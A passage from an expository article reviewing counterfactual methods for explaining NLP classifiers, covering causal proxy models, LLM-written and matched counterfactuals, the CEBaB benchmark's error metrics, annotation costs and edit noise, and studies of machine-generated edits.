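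The simpler variant appends an artificial word to the review. There are twelve such words, one for each combination of concept and value, such as "food negative". They start as random numbers and get their meaning from training. Let f be the explained model, p the proxy, x a review, x′ its counterfactual and w the word for the change. The proxy learns by minimising

loss = CE( f(x), p(x) ) + 3 × CE( f(x′), p(x, w) )

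where CE is the cross-entropy, CE(a, b) = −Σ a_k log b_k, summed over the classes. For a given list a, it is smallest when b equals a. The first term rewards copying the explained model on real texts, and the second rewards predicting its output on the counterfactual without seeing that text. (The paper also flattens both lists of probabilities first, so that unlikely classes count for more.)

After training, the proxy no longer needs x′, and the estimated effect is p(x, w) − f(x). For the lobster review, f(x) was (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.20). If the proxy takes the review and the word for "food negative" as input and returns (0.22, 0.38, 0.27, 0.10, 0.03), the estimate is (+0.17, +0.28, +0.07, −0.35, −0.17). Its L2 distance from the reference effect is 0.05.

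The other variant reserves part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept and changes the concept there instead of adding a word. In BERT, the first position of the text is represented by 768 numbers at the tenth of twelve layers, and these are divided equally among the four concepts, 192 each. To make the food negative in the lobster review, the proxy first processes a different review with negative food, such as the one about the cold pasta, and saves its 192 food numbers. It then processes the lobster review, overwrites the food numbers with the saved ones, and continues through the remaining layers. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and training a network to behave correctly under it is called interchange intervention training.

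The training target is again the explained model's output on the counterfactual with the terrible lobster. The lobster review praises the food, so the proxy can only learn that the food is now bad from the overwritten numbers. This forces it to store its information about food there. The pasta review may also differ from the lobster review on the room or the noise. If the food numbers carried that difference along, the output would move away from the target, so training discourages this. An extra term in the loss trains a small network to predict each concept's label from that concept's numbers.

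### Two sources of training pairs

Both variants need pairs of x and x′. CEBaB's human edits give 19,684 training pairs, counting each pair in both directions. Pairs can also be sampled without human editors from the 1,755 training texts that the paper calls observational. This method pairs texts whose labels differ in only one concept and treats one as the counterfactual of the other, much as the Approx baseline does. It yields 74,574 pairs because a text can have many such partners.

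The paper also tests GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a writer of counterfactuals. Its prompt contains example pairs followed by the review to change. Six human-edited pairs served as examples in one version, and four sampled pairs in the other. These are the paper's L2 errors with five classes:

| Explained model | Best earlier result | Word, sampled pairs | Slices, sampled pairs | GPT-3, sampled pairs | Word, human edits | Slices, human edits | GPT-3, human edits |
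|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

With human edits, the word variant's error is 29% to 41% below the best earlier result, which came from S-Learner for all four models. With sampled pairs, the better of the two variants is 12% to 19% below it. Direction also improves. For BERT, the proxies get a cosine distance of about 0.45 with sampled pairs and 0.35 with human edits, compared with 0.53 for a random review. The paper claims a large margin over earlier methods in every setting. The one exception is the slice variant with sampled pairs for RoBERTa, which only ties the best earlier norm difference, at 0.45.

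GPT-3 depends most on the source of its examples. The human edits show it how to change a remark and leave the rest of the review alone. In the sampled examples, the "after" text is another diner's review that has nothing in common with the original except the labels, and GPT-3 imitates that too. For example, it turned a disappointed review of a celebrity chef's restaurant into a single sentence saying that the service was amazing and the food alright, with no mention of the chef or the complaint about cost.

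### What makes the proxy work

Adding the same training pairs to S-Learner lowered its L2 error for BERT only from 0.74 to 0.73. The paper concludes that the proxies succeed because of the counterfactual term in the loss, not the extra data. S-Learner is a weak test of this, because it reduces every review to four labels and can learn little more from an edit. An experiment on the slice variant is more convincing. Removing the counterfactual term raised that variant's L2 error for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79, while removing the term for reading the labels raised it only to 0.47.

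The choice of the second review also matters. Drawing it at random, without regard to its label, raised the L2 error for RoBERTa from 0.47 to 0.72. The labels don't have to come from people, since the error was 0.44 with labels predicted by the proxy's own small network.

The method has two practical drawbacks. It needs a new proxy for every explained model, and each proxy starts from a copy of that model's weights, although the paper describes the model as a black box. If a model is available only through an interface, nobody outside the company that runs it could use the method.

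The paper suggests using the proxy in place of the explained model, so that one model both makes the predictions and explains them. This loses little accuracy at predicting ratings. With human edits, the slice variant of BERT scores 0.69 against 0.70 for the original, RoBERTa 0.71 against 0.70, GPT-2 0.68 against 0.65, and the LSTM 0.59 against 0.60. The proxies also explain their own predictions better than those of the original models, with L2 errors of 0.38, 0.37, 0.36 and 0.42, in the same order.

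Another supposed benefit of the slice variant is that each concept has a known place in the network. The paper traces how much each word contributes to a positive rating through one concept's numbers alone. Its example is a review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. In a proxy trained without the label term, "loud" counts against the restaurant through the noise numbers, and food contributes +1.11 in total. In the complete version, shown in an appendix, food contributes −0.88, as if praising the pasta had lowered the rating. One review is weak evidence, but a low error on CEBaB evidently doesn't guarantee that the numbers reserved for food behave as a reader would expect. Another experiment set the food to unknown in every review, which weakened the correlation between the food label and BERT's predicted rating by 57.5% but also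 changed the correlations for the other concepts.

### Writing the missing text

A text generator writes the counterfactual itself, whereas a proxy predicts the model's output on it. The model being explained is then run on the new text, so one set of edits can test any number of models. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* develops this approach and supports it with a theory of order-faithfulness.

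The prompt states which concept to change, its old and new values, and which concepts to leave alone, as determined by a causal graph. In CEBaB's graph, the diner's experience influences all four concepts, so when service changes, food, ambiance and noise have to stay fixed. The star rating has to be free to change because service influences it. If an editor had to make the waiter friendly but keep the review at two stars, they would have to make something else worse.

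Mediators should also be free to change if the aim is to measure a concept's total effect. CEBaB's graph has no arrows between concepts, so the paper illustrates this with an invented patient who reports a severe cough and a sore throat. A severe cough can cause a sore throat. The paper asked GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, to make the cough weaker and told it that this could affect the throat. The sore throat stayed largely the same in one of the two printed answers and became milder in the other. Either could be right for an individual patient, but the average over many answers is only right if the throat improves as often in GPT-4's texts as it would in reality. The paper acknowledges that language models may get this frequency wrong and suggests reweighting the answers, but does not test this solution.

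For CEBaB, the paper compares three generators. Two use the 2023 version of ChatGPT, one with no examples in the prompt and the other with three. The examples require only 12 human edits in total, three for each concept. The third generator is T5, a much smaller language model trained on the human edits in CEBaB's inclusive training set.

### Finding a better match

Generating text for every question is slow, so the paper also looks for a better way to pick an existing review. Approx chooses at random among reviews with the right labels. The alternative is to use an embedding network, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and to treat texts with similar lists as similar. An ordinary embedding mostly reflects what the texts are about, so the network has to learn which similarities matter for a causal comparison.

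It learns from four sets of texts for each review. The paper illustrates them with the lobster review when the service changes to positive:

| Set | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Only the service has changed |
| Matches | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | Another review with the wanted labels |
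| Misspecified counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | An edit that changed the wrong concept |
| Misspecified matches | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | Another review with other labels |

ChatGPT writes up to ten counterfactuals for each review, as well as the misspecified counterfactuals. A classifier that predicts concept labels sorts the other reviews into matches and misspecified matches. It also discards counterfactuals in which ChatGPT changed a second concept by mistake.

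Training should make the embedding rank the four sets in the order of the table, from most to least similar to the original review. The loss has six parts, one for each pair of sets, and each part compares a set that should be closer with one that should be further away:

loss = −log [ Σ₊ exp(s/τ) / ( Σ₊ exp(s/τ) + Σ₋ exp(s/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity between the review and another text, measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The sums run over the texts that should be closer (₊) and further away (₋). With one text of each kind, the loss is 0.31 if their similarities to the review are 0.9 and 0.8 respectively, and 1.31 if those values are swapped. Training reduces the loss, which pushes the similarities into the right order.

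To explain a prediction, the method collects reviews that have the new value of the changed concept, picks the one closest to the original, and takes the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two. The paper lists 1,463 texts in CEBaB's exclusive training set. It used half to train the embedding and the other half as the pool of candidates, so the pool has only roughly 700 texts, and fewer still have any particular value of a concept.

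### Scores for generation and matching

The paper explains five models. DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict star ratings from CEBaB's texts. The other two, the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had no such training. The paper prompts them to rate a review and uses the probabilities they give to the digits 1 to 5.

The overall columns below show the errors averaged over all five models and three distances. "Ten texts" means the method averages its estimates from ten generated edits or ten matched reviews.

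| Method | Human edits used | BERT, L2, one text | BERT, L2, ten texts | Overall, one text | Overall, ten texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Those in the training set | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 12 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | None | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Causal embedding | None | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | None | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
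| General-purpose embedding | None | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random candidate | None | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

All three generators beat every matching method by a wide margin. T5 with ten edits has the lowest errors, with a cosine distance and a norm difference of 0.23 each for BERT. Generation probably does better because an edited lobster review keeps the original's prices, wording and degree of annoyance, which another person's review with the same four labels usually doesn't share.

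Among the matching methods, the causal embedding has the lowest overall error. An embedding trained to predict star ratings does much worse, with an overall error of 0.66 for one text, the same as choosing a candidate at random. This is probably because it looks for reviews with the same rating as the original, which makes the estimated effect close to zero, as does telling an editor to keep the stars fixed.

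The results don't show that the causal embedding needs ChatGPT's counterfactuals. Trained without them, it had an average L2 error of 0.66 over the five models, compared with 0.65 for the full method and 0.75 for Approx. Removing other parts of the loss made just as little difference. The parts mattered only when other texts were added to the candidate pool. With misspecified counterfactuals among the candidates, the full method's L2 error was 0.70, compared with 0.83 when that set was left out of training.

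The paper also added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, and the overall error fell to 0.09, below that of any generator. It suggests that the method could be the best explainer with a rich enough pool. That seems too generous, since the pool in this test contained the texts that determine the reference effects. But the experiment shows that the embedding can identify a true counterfactual when the pool contains one, so the poor pool is the main limit on the method's performance.

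### Why ten texts are better than one

Averaging over ten texts lowers L2 and cosine distance for every method and every explained model. According to the paper, each approximate counterfactual has its own error, and these errors partly cancel. There is also a mathematical reason. Even for poor matches, the distance from the reference effect to the average of ten estimates can never be larger than the average of the ten separate distances.

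Random candidates benefit greatly from this. They share only the changed concept's new value with the true counterfactual, but ten of them have an overall error of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a single Approx match. This fits the earlier explanation that S-Learner had a lower L2 error than Approx because it averages over many reviews.

According to the paper, averaging improves every method tested, but not on every distance. With averaging, the norm difference of the causal embedding got slightly worse for BERT (0.39 to 0.41) and RoBERTa (0.37 to 0.38). Averaging tends to shrink the estimates, as S-Learner does.

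Adding matches from a ranked list eventually increases the error, because each match is less similar than the one before. For explanations of DistilBERT with the causal embedding, the L2 error was lowest with around 20 matches and returned to its initial level after about 100. The paper's setting of ten matches was arbitrary, so it was not tuned to favor the paper's own method.

### Running cost

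The paper timed how long each method takes to explain predictions, in seconds:

| Method | One review, one text | One review, ten texts | 100 reviews, one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 84 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 2.52 | 2.98 | 252 |
| Approx | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Causal embedding | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Approx is slower than the embedding because it must first predict the labels of the three other concepts with three separate classifiers. Retrieving more matches with the embedding takes no extra computation, since it has already ranked the whole pool.

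The paper describes its matching method as up to 1,000 times faster than generation. By its figures for 100 reviews, matching is about 930 times faster than ChatGPT and about 310 times faster than T5. Even these ratios overstate the difference. The generators evidently processed the reviews one after another, since their times for 100 reviews are exactly 100 times those for one. The matching method processed them together on a graphics processor, which T5 could also do. On the other hand, the table leaves out the work of training the embedding for each concept and of having ChatGPT write the training texts beforehand.

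In money, generation was already cheap. Writing about 4,000 counterfactuals with GPT-3 in 2022 cost the causal proxy project around 50 dollars.

### The same methods on tweets

The paper also introduces a second test set, because CEBaB was the only such set with human edits. It consists of tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, and the models being explained predict whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral toward its subject. The concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. GPT-4 first rewrote 70% of the tweets to suit invented writers, such as a teenage girl. It then wrote the counterfactuals for the 500 test tweets, for instance by rewriting the teenage girl's tweet as a teenage farmer's. For each test tweet, the matching methods could only choose among tweets on other subjects.

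The ranking stayed the same. ChatGPT without examples had L2 errors of 0.22 and 0.36 for the two explained models, compared with 0.46 and 0.71 for the causal embedding and 0.54 and 0.73 for Approx. The embedding was only slightly better than Approx for the second model. The paper acknowledges that its reference texts are machine-written. GPT-4 wrote them, which also favours ChatGPT, since both come from the same company and may make a tweet sound like a farmer's in similar ways.

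### Is it fair to learn from the answer key?

The proxies trained on human edits, T5 and the prompts with examples all learned from human-written edits, which the methods in the 2022 comparison did not have. These were edits of other reviews, but the same pool of crowdworkers also wrote the test edits.

This doesn't explain all of their advantage. ChatGPT without examples used no human edits, and its overall error of 0.32 is much closer to T5's 0.28 than to Approx's 0.58. The older methods also gained little from the same data. Approx's L2 error for BERT fell from 0.81 to 0.79 when its candidates included human-edited texts, and S-Learner improved by 0.01.

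The human edits mattered far more to the proxies and to GPT-3, whose errors for BERT were 0.15 to 0.26 higher with sampled pairs. Part of this gap is legitimate, because methods learn from human edits that a counterfactual leaves the rest of the review unchanged. Sampled pairs instead lead them to expect a review by a different diner.

The other part may come from the editors' habits. If the crowdworkers usually made bad food sound terrible rather than disappointing, a method trained on their edits would learn to predict large drops in the rating and score well, even though the ideal effect averages over all the ways the diner might have described a bad meal. Abraham and colleagues found that a language model could barely tell which worker had written a text, so the methods are unlikely to have benefited from individual styles. But their test would not have detected a habit that all the workers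 shared.

The sampled pairs aren't a completely clean alternative either, because the proxies stopped training when their cosine distance on the development set no longer improved, and that set consists of human edits. The slice variant had a further advantage because *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* chose its layer and number of values per concept by test score, then reported the test scores for the best choice. This selection probably had little effect on the results, since the word variant didn't need it and does nearly as well.

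Comparing the two papers requires some care because one averages over edit pairs and the other over 24 concept changes, and they trained their classifiers separately. However, Approx's scores for BERT are almost the same in both, at 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44 for the three distances in one and 0.81, 0.58 and 0.45 in the other. It is therefore reasonable to say that ChatGPT without examples, with an L2 error of 0.47, roughly matches a proxy trained on 19,684 human pairs, with 0.45, and that the difference of 0.02 is too small to call the proxy better.

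The relevant scores depend on what data the user has and whether it can be shared. Someone explaining a classifier for insurance complaints will rarely have thousands of edited complaints, so the results for T5 and for the proxies with human edits don't apply. For BERT, the remaining options have L2 errors of 0.42 for ChatGPT with ten edits, 0.60 to 0.63 for a proxy with sampled pairs, and 0.63 for the causal embedding with ten matches. If the complaints are too confidential to send to an outside company, only the proxy and the embedding remain. The embedding would then have to be trained without texts from ChatGPT, but leaving them out made little difference on CEBaB.

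A method that has never seen a human edit can still have a lower error on CEBaB because it edits reviews the way the crowdworkers did. ChatGPT and the crowdworkers both received a stranger's review and an instruction to change one thing, and both tended to leave the rest of the wording alone. A real change in the service might also have altered how the diner felt about the price, for example. If both sets of edits leave that out, it will be missing from both the reference effect and ChatGPT's estimate, so the error will not increase.

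## What do human edits cost, and what do they miss?

In 2020, Feder and colleagues judged manual rewriting too slow and costly for large datasets. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues paid 254 workers $0.25 for each edit and $0.35 for each batch of ten texts to label or rate. At that rate, the dataset's 12,790 edits cost roughly $3,200, excluding labeling and rating.

| Task | Amount of work | Cost at these rates |
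|---|---|---|
| Editing | 12,790 edits | $3,197.50 |
| Star ratings | 15,089 texts, five workers each | $2,640.58 |
| Concept labels | 46,653 labels, five workers each | $8,164.28 |

The totals are calculated from the pay rates and the size of the dataset, not taken from a published budget. Editing and rating together come to about $5,840. This is a lower bound because it leaves out Amazon's fees, any trial runs and the researchers' own time.

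The figure for concept labels is less certain because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a batch of ten meant ten judgements of one concept in one text. This fits the data, since different workers judged the service and the noise in the review of the overbooked restaurant. The second is that workers judged every label afresh, with none carried over from an original to its edit. If both assumptions hold, the whole dataset cost about $14,000, and checking the texts cost more than three times as much as writing them.

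Checking also took most of the time in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which asked annotators to alter test examples slightly so that the correct answer changed. For one dataset of debating claims, each example took about three minutes. One person spent a minute negating the claim, and two others spent a minute each on its labels.

### More concepts, more values, longer texts

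The cost of a complete set of edits for one review grows with the number of concepts and the number of values each can take. Each concept needs one edit for every value it doesn't already have, so a review with k concepts and v possible values per concept needs k × (v − 1) edits. Five workers then rate every text and label every concept in it.

| Design | Edits | Edit pairs | Editing | Ratings | Labels | Total | Cost per pair |
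|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four concepts, three values (CEBaB) | 8 | 12 | $2.00 | $1.58 | $6.30 | $9.88 | $0.82 |
| Eight concepts, three values | 16 | 24 | $4.00 | $2.98 | $23.80 | $30.78 | $1.28 |
| Four concepts, five values | 16 | 40 | $4.00 | $2.98 | $11.90 | $18.88 | $0.47 |

Doubling the number of concepts triples the total cost, because it requires twice as many edits and each edit needs twice as many labels. Adding values to a concept is much cheaper, since each new version of a remark forms a pair with all the others. But finer values would probably make it harder for three of five workers to agree on a label.

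Each pair cost more than the table suggests. A complete set of edits for all 2,299 originals would have given 27,588 pairs, but CEBaB has 9,768 because some edits don't exist, some labels are missing, and some edits changed more than one label. At an estimated total of $14,000, each pair cost about $1.43.

These prices also depend on the reviews being short. At $15 an hour, $0.25 pays for one minute of work. *CORE* (2022), a project on generating edited texts, also hired Mechanical Turk workers. It aimed to pay at least $15 an hour and paid $0.75 per example. At that price, CEBaB's edits alone would have cost $9,592.50.

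In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had workers turn negative film reviews into positive ones and the reverse, changing no more than necessary. The researchers first dropped the longest 20% of the reviews to keep the task manageable, but an edit still took about five minutes in their pilot studies. They paid $0.65 per edit, or $7.80 an hour, and the whole study, including a second task with shorter texts, cost $10,778.14.

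In the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, texts average 311 to 351 words, depending on the dataset, and there are at least eight concepts. If each edit took five minutes, as with the film reviews, and editors earned $15 an hour, 16 edits of one text would cost $20 before anyone checked them. Editing a thousand originals would cost $20,000, and each of the five raters would have to read 17 versions of every text. CEBaB was affordable, but its design would be expensive to use on the long documents for which people might most want explanations.

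### Where the data are thin

Toker and colleagues criticise CEBaB for covering only one domain, with short, simple texts and four concepts in simple relationships. Longer texts cost more to edit, and they are also harder to edit consistently. In a review of one or two sentences, the opinion of the food is often a single phrase that an editor or a language model can find and replace. A longer text may refer to a concept in several places, so changing only one of them makes the text contradict itself.

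Within the four concepts, the pairs are unevenly distributed:

| Concept | Negative and positive | Negative and unknown | Positive and unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 |

CEBaB as a whole has more than six times as many pairs for removing a complaint about the food as for removing one about the noise. The test set has about 11% of the texts, so if the pairs are spread in proportion, it has roughly 150 of the food pairs and 23 of the noise pairs.

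Errors on those 23 pairs would barely affect a plain average over all pairs. Averaging first within each concept change gives the 23 pairs as much total weight as the 150, so a few odd edits among them could noticeably shift the final score.

The pairs also test only one change at a time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict those answers, lists this as a common pitfall in choosing counterfactuals. It instead uses existing records from data tables, and measures how close two records are by counting the features that differ. Testing two changes at once on CEBaB wouldn't need new edits, because two edits aimed at different concepts differ in exactly two labels, and a full set of nine texts contains 24 such pairs. But each editor changed only one thing in the original, so no version of the lobster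 review has both terrible lobster and lousy decor. We can't use the set to test whether a complaint about the decor still matters to the model once the food is bad.

### Two edits with the same goal

Each reference effect depends on one editor's wording, and a small sample in CEBaB shows how much the wording matters. In 176 cases, CEBaB has two edits of the same original with the same goal, such as making the review negative about the food. In 132 of these, both edits have a majority star rating. Abraham and colleagues report that most of the pairs differ by at most one star and that the average ratings usually differ only slightly. They conclude that the editing is somewhat noisy but that the noise has no major impact on the final rating.

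That conclusion seems reasonable for averages over hundreds of pairs, but less reassuring for the individual effects that the ICaCE-Error measures. Changing the service from negative to positive raises readers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average. If a second editor's version could easily have received one star more or less, the noise in a single reference effect can be as large as the effect. But majority ratings exaggerate small differences, as the review with "above average" food showed, so the true noise is probably smaller than a one-star gap suggests.

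Running the explained model on both edits would give a more useful number than readers' ratings. If the model's output on each edit equals its average output over all possible wordings plus an independent random error, the mean squared distance between the two outputs is twice the mean squared error of one. A method that predicted the ideal effect exactly would still be off by the error of one edit, so the lowest achievable root-mean-square error is about 0.71 times the root-mean-square distance between the two outputs. If that distance were 0.40, no method could be expected to get below 0.28 without predicting the editors' particular choices.

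Averaging over several edits per goal would reduce the noise. Toker and colleagues mention this option for machine-written counterfactuals, and the same arithmetic applies to human-written ones. Using four independent editors per goal would halve the random error, but the editing would cost four times as much.

Human edits are probably noisier for longer texts. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and compared which words they had replaced and where they had inserted new ones. In reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), both workers had changed 41.6% of the places that either had changed. In the longest reviews, with 301 to 329 tokens, the figure was 16.2%. Two people can make a review equally positive by changing different places, so low overlap doesn't prove that the effects differ, but the model does receive different texts.

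### Edits that changed too much

Averaging can't remove an error that many editors share, and some edits fail in a way that the labels don't register. Abraham and colleagues print eight randomly selected edit pairs, one of which consists of these two texts:

| Text | Goal of the edit | Votes on ambiance | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak! | Ambiance negative | Three negative, two unknown | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
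| We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak! | Ambiance unknown | Three unknown, one negative, one positive | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 |

Both texts are edits of the same original, which the sample doesn't include. The second editor had to hide the diner's opinion of the ambiance. The edited text expresses delight with the whole afternoon, and most workers correctly judged that it doesn't specifically mention the ambiance. That label matches the goal, so the edit counts as a success. Neither text mentions the food, the service or the noise, so the other labels can't reveal the problem either.

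On paper, removing a complaint about the ambiance raised the rating from one star to five. On average, this change raises readers' ratings by 0.91 stars. Suppose the explained model is certain that the original text has one star and the edited text has five. The reference effect is then −1 for one star and +1 for five stars, a vector of length 1.41.

A better edit might have been "We spent our afternoon at Shorebreak", which a model would probably give about three stars. An explanation method that predicted this change would estimate −1 for one star and +1 for three stars. That estimate's L2 distance from the reference effect is 1.41, the same as for an estimate of no effect. To score well on this pair, a method would have to predict that hiding a complaint turns a very negative review into a very positive one.

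Another pair in the sample has a milder form of the same fault. The original says that "this is a HOTEL restaurant", and its majority rating is three stars. The editor had to make the noise negative and replaced "a HOTEL" with "an extremely loud", which brought the rating down to one star. The edit also removed the remark about the hotel, so the reference effect combines both changes. CEBaB has no label for the type of restaurant, so the two texts still count as differing only in noise.

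Eight pairs are far too few to estimate how common such faults are. In the datasheet, Abraham and colleagues write that they know of no errors but that it is safe to assume there are some. Editors may often have hidden a complaint about the ambiance by making the review more cheerful in general. This might explain why removing such a complaint raises readers' ratings by 0.91 stars on average, almost as much as turning it into praise, which raises them by 0.93. For food, the two effects are 1.37 and 1.84. However, the two ambiance averages come from different reviews, so their similarity could be a coincidence.

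### How far the checks go

Abraham and colleagues checked for three other problems, each of which could bias the scores differently.

The first was that editors might have recognisable styles, which would make methods that learn from human edits look better than they are. As described earlier, a language model could barely identify the five most prolific workers. It did no better with more workers. It was right 14% of the time with ten workers, against 10% for random guessing, and 11% of the time with fifteen, against 7%. On the score that counts every worker equally, it did worse than random guessing in both cases. Individual style is therefore unlikely to have affected the results much.

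All the workers may share some habits, which would be a more serious problem, and this check can't detect them. Kaushik and colleagues describe an example from SNLI, a dataset in which crowdworkers wrote a second sentence that follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier could identify the relation from the second sentence alone about 69% of the time, because the workers used similar strategies to write each kind of sentence.

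Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews also suggest that edited texts differ systematically from natural ones. An LSTM trained on the edited reviews correctly classified 89.1% of other edited reviews but only 62.5% of originals. Part of this gap is deliberate, because an edited review keeps the original's subject but takes the opposite label. But the edited reviews were also easier to classify, since an LSTM trained on the originals correctly classified only 79.3% of other originals. Perhaps the editors expressed opinions in more uniform ways. For CEBaB, a useful further check would be to train a classifier to distinguish the diners' own reviews from the edited ones.

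The second problem was that some workers judged their own edits. A worker who has just tried to make the food sound bad will probably agree that it does, which would inflate the 99% success rate and let failed edits into the pairs. But leaving out those workers' votes changed the majority in only 24 of the 642 cases. Even if all 24 edits had failed, the success rate would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, so this bias is negligible.

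The third problem was that readers disagreed on some texts, leaving them without a majority rating. Excluding every group with such a text from the development and test sets is a strict filter. Groups average between six and seven texts, and 88% of texts have a majority rating, so only about 43% of groups would pass if disagreements were spread at random. Disagreements probably cluster in certain groups, which would make the real share higher.

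The filter removes ambiguous reviews, which are also harder to rate, so classifiers look more accurate than they would on ordinary reviews. Its effect on explanation methods' scores is less clear. Clear-cut reviews are easier to describe with four labels, which should help S-Learner and the Approx baseline. But a model is probably also more confident about them, so an edit that changes its prediction shifts more probability, and larger reference effects tend to raise L2 errors.

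The filter doesn't remove edits that changed too much, and may even keep them more often than careful ones. Readers easily agree about a wholly negative or wholly positive review, but a careful edit that leaves a review mixed is more likely to split their votes. The Shorebreak pair is in the development set, so it passed the filter. The filter wasn't necessary for testing explanations, because the ICaCE-Error uses the concept labels and the model's outputs but not the star ratings. The excluded groups could have formed a second test set of ambiguous reviews.

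## How well do language models write counterfactuals?

GPT-3's edits cost just over a cent each in 2022, while crowdworkers earned $0.25 for each CEBaB edit. ChatGPT's edits later gave fairly accurate estimates on CEBaB, but that test uses the human edits as ground truth, so it can't show whether machine edits could replace them in a new benchmark. To find out, we have to read the edited texts and check that each edit changes what it was supposed to change, leaves everything else alone and reads like something a person would write.

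Most studies of machine edits concern label-flipping counterfactuals, so their results apply only partly to edits that change one concept.

### Scoring an edit

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, print an example that is short enough to score by hand. The original sentence is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." A language model has to make it positive with as few changes as possible, and two different prompts lead to two different edits:

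| | Edited text | Words changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | 7 | 7 / 11 = 0.64 |
| Edit B | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. | 3 | 3 / 11 = 0.27 |

The usual measure of success is the flip rate, the share of edits that change the label. The label can be a classifier's prediction or the one a human reader would give, and the two flip rates can differ a lot. The comparable figure for CEBaB's human-written edits is 99%, the share for which most workers saw the intended concept value.

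The distance is like the one that Abraham and colleagues computed for CEBaB's edits, but it counts inserted, deleted and replaced words instead of characters and divides the count by the length of the original. Edit A replaces "dull" and "predictable" and shortens the last five words to two, which takes two more replacements and three deletions. An edit that adds a lot of text can have a distance above 1. Some studies also use an embedding network to measure how similar the two texts are in meaning, with a maximum similarity of 1.

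Fluency is usually measured by perplexity. A language model, often GPT-2, reads the edit and gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p )

For three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity is 4.6. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. This isn't always better, because a faithful edit of an oddly written review should still be odd.

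Kalyvas and colleagues also measure how well a model's edits agree with human judgment. They use existing datasets in which people marked the passages that justify a label, and compute the share of an edit's changes that fall inside those passages. If people had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage", edit B would score 3/3 and edit A 5/7, because edit A also removes "the audience". A high score means that the model edits the passages people would mark, but the classifier may depend on something else.

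### One attempt or several

Flipping a film review is now easy for a good language model, but other tasks remain hard. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, had three open models edit texts to change the prediction of a BERT classifier. One method uses a single prompt. In the other, which they call iFlip, the classifier reads each edit, and if its answer hasn't changed to the target, the writer gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed limit. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to it, or the writer's own criticism of its edit. These are the flip rates for a single prompt and for iFlip with self-criticism:

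| Texts | OLMo 2 (7B), single | iFlip | Qwen3 (32B), single | iFlip | Llama 3.3 (70B), single | iFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 59% | 98% | 68% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| News topics | 31% | 74% | 16% | 73% | 42% | 90% |
| Inference, first sentence | 31% | 64% | 45% | 60% | 40% | 57% |
| Inference, second sentence | 40% | 77% | 52% | 75% | 53% | 68% |

The figures in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters. The inference texts are sentence pairs from SNLI, which have three possible labels.

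For news, the higher flip rate came with a drop in the similarity of Llama's edits to the original, from 0.71 to 0.53. For film reviews, similarity rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) had already found this trade-off for news. GPT-4 flipped 85% of predictions with a similarity of 0.63, while two earlier OpenAI models flipped 37% with a similarity of about 0.88. Turning a sports story into a business story means replacing most of its content, whereas an edit can change the opinion in a film review and keep the subject. CEBaB's edits to restaurant reviews are more like the film review edits, so the film review figures are probably more relevant.

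### Machine edits next to human ones

The newer studies rarely give human writers the same test as the models. The most direct comparison is still Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, which tested six models on film reviews, SNLI and hate speech. Its human reference texts are film reviews and SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers edited, film reviews that experts edited for the 2020 contrast-set project, and human counterfactuals from a 2021 hate speech dataset.

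Each model received the most similar human-edited pair as an example. It then had to pick out the words that decide the label, find replacements and put them into the text.

| Writer | Film reviews: perplexity | Distance | Flip rate | Inference, second sentence: distance | Flip rate | Hate speech: distance | Flip rate |
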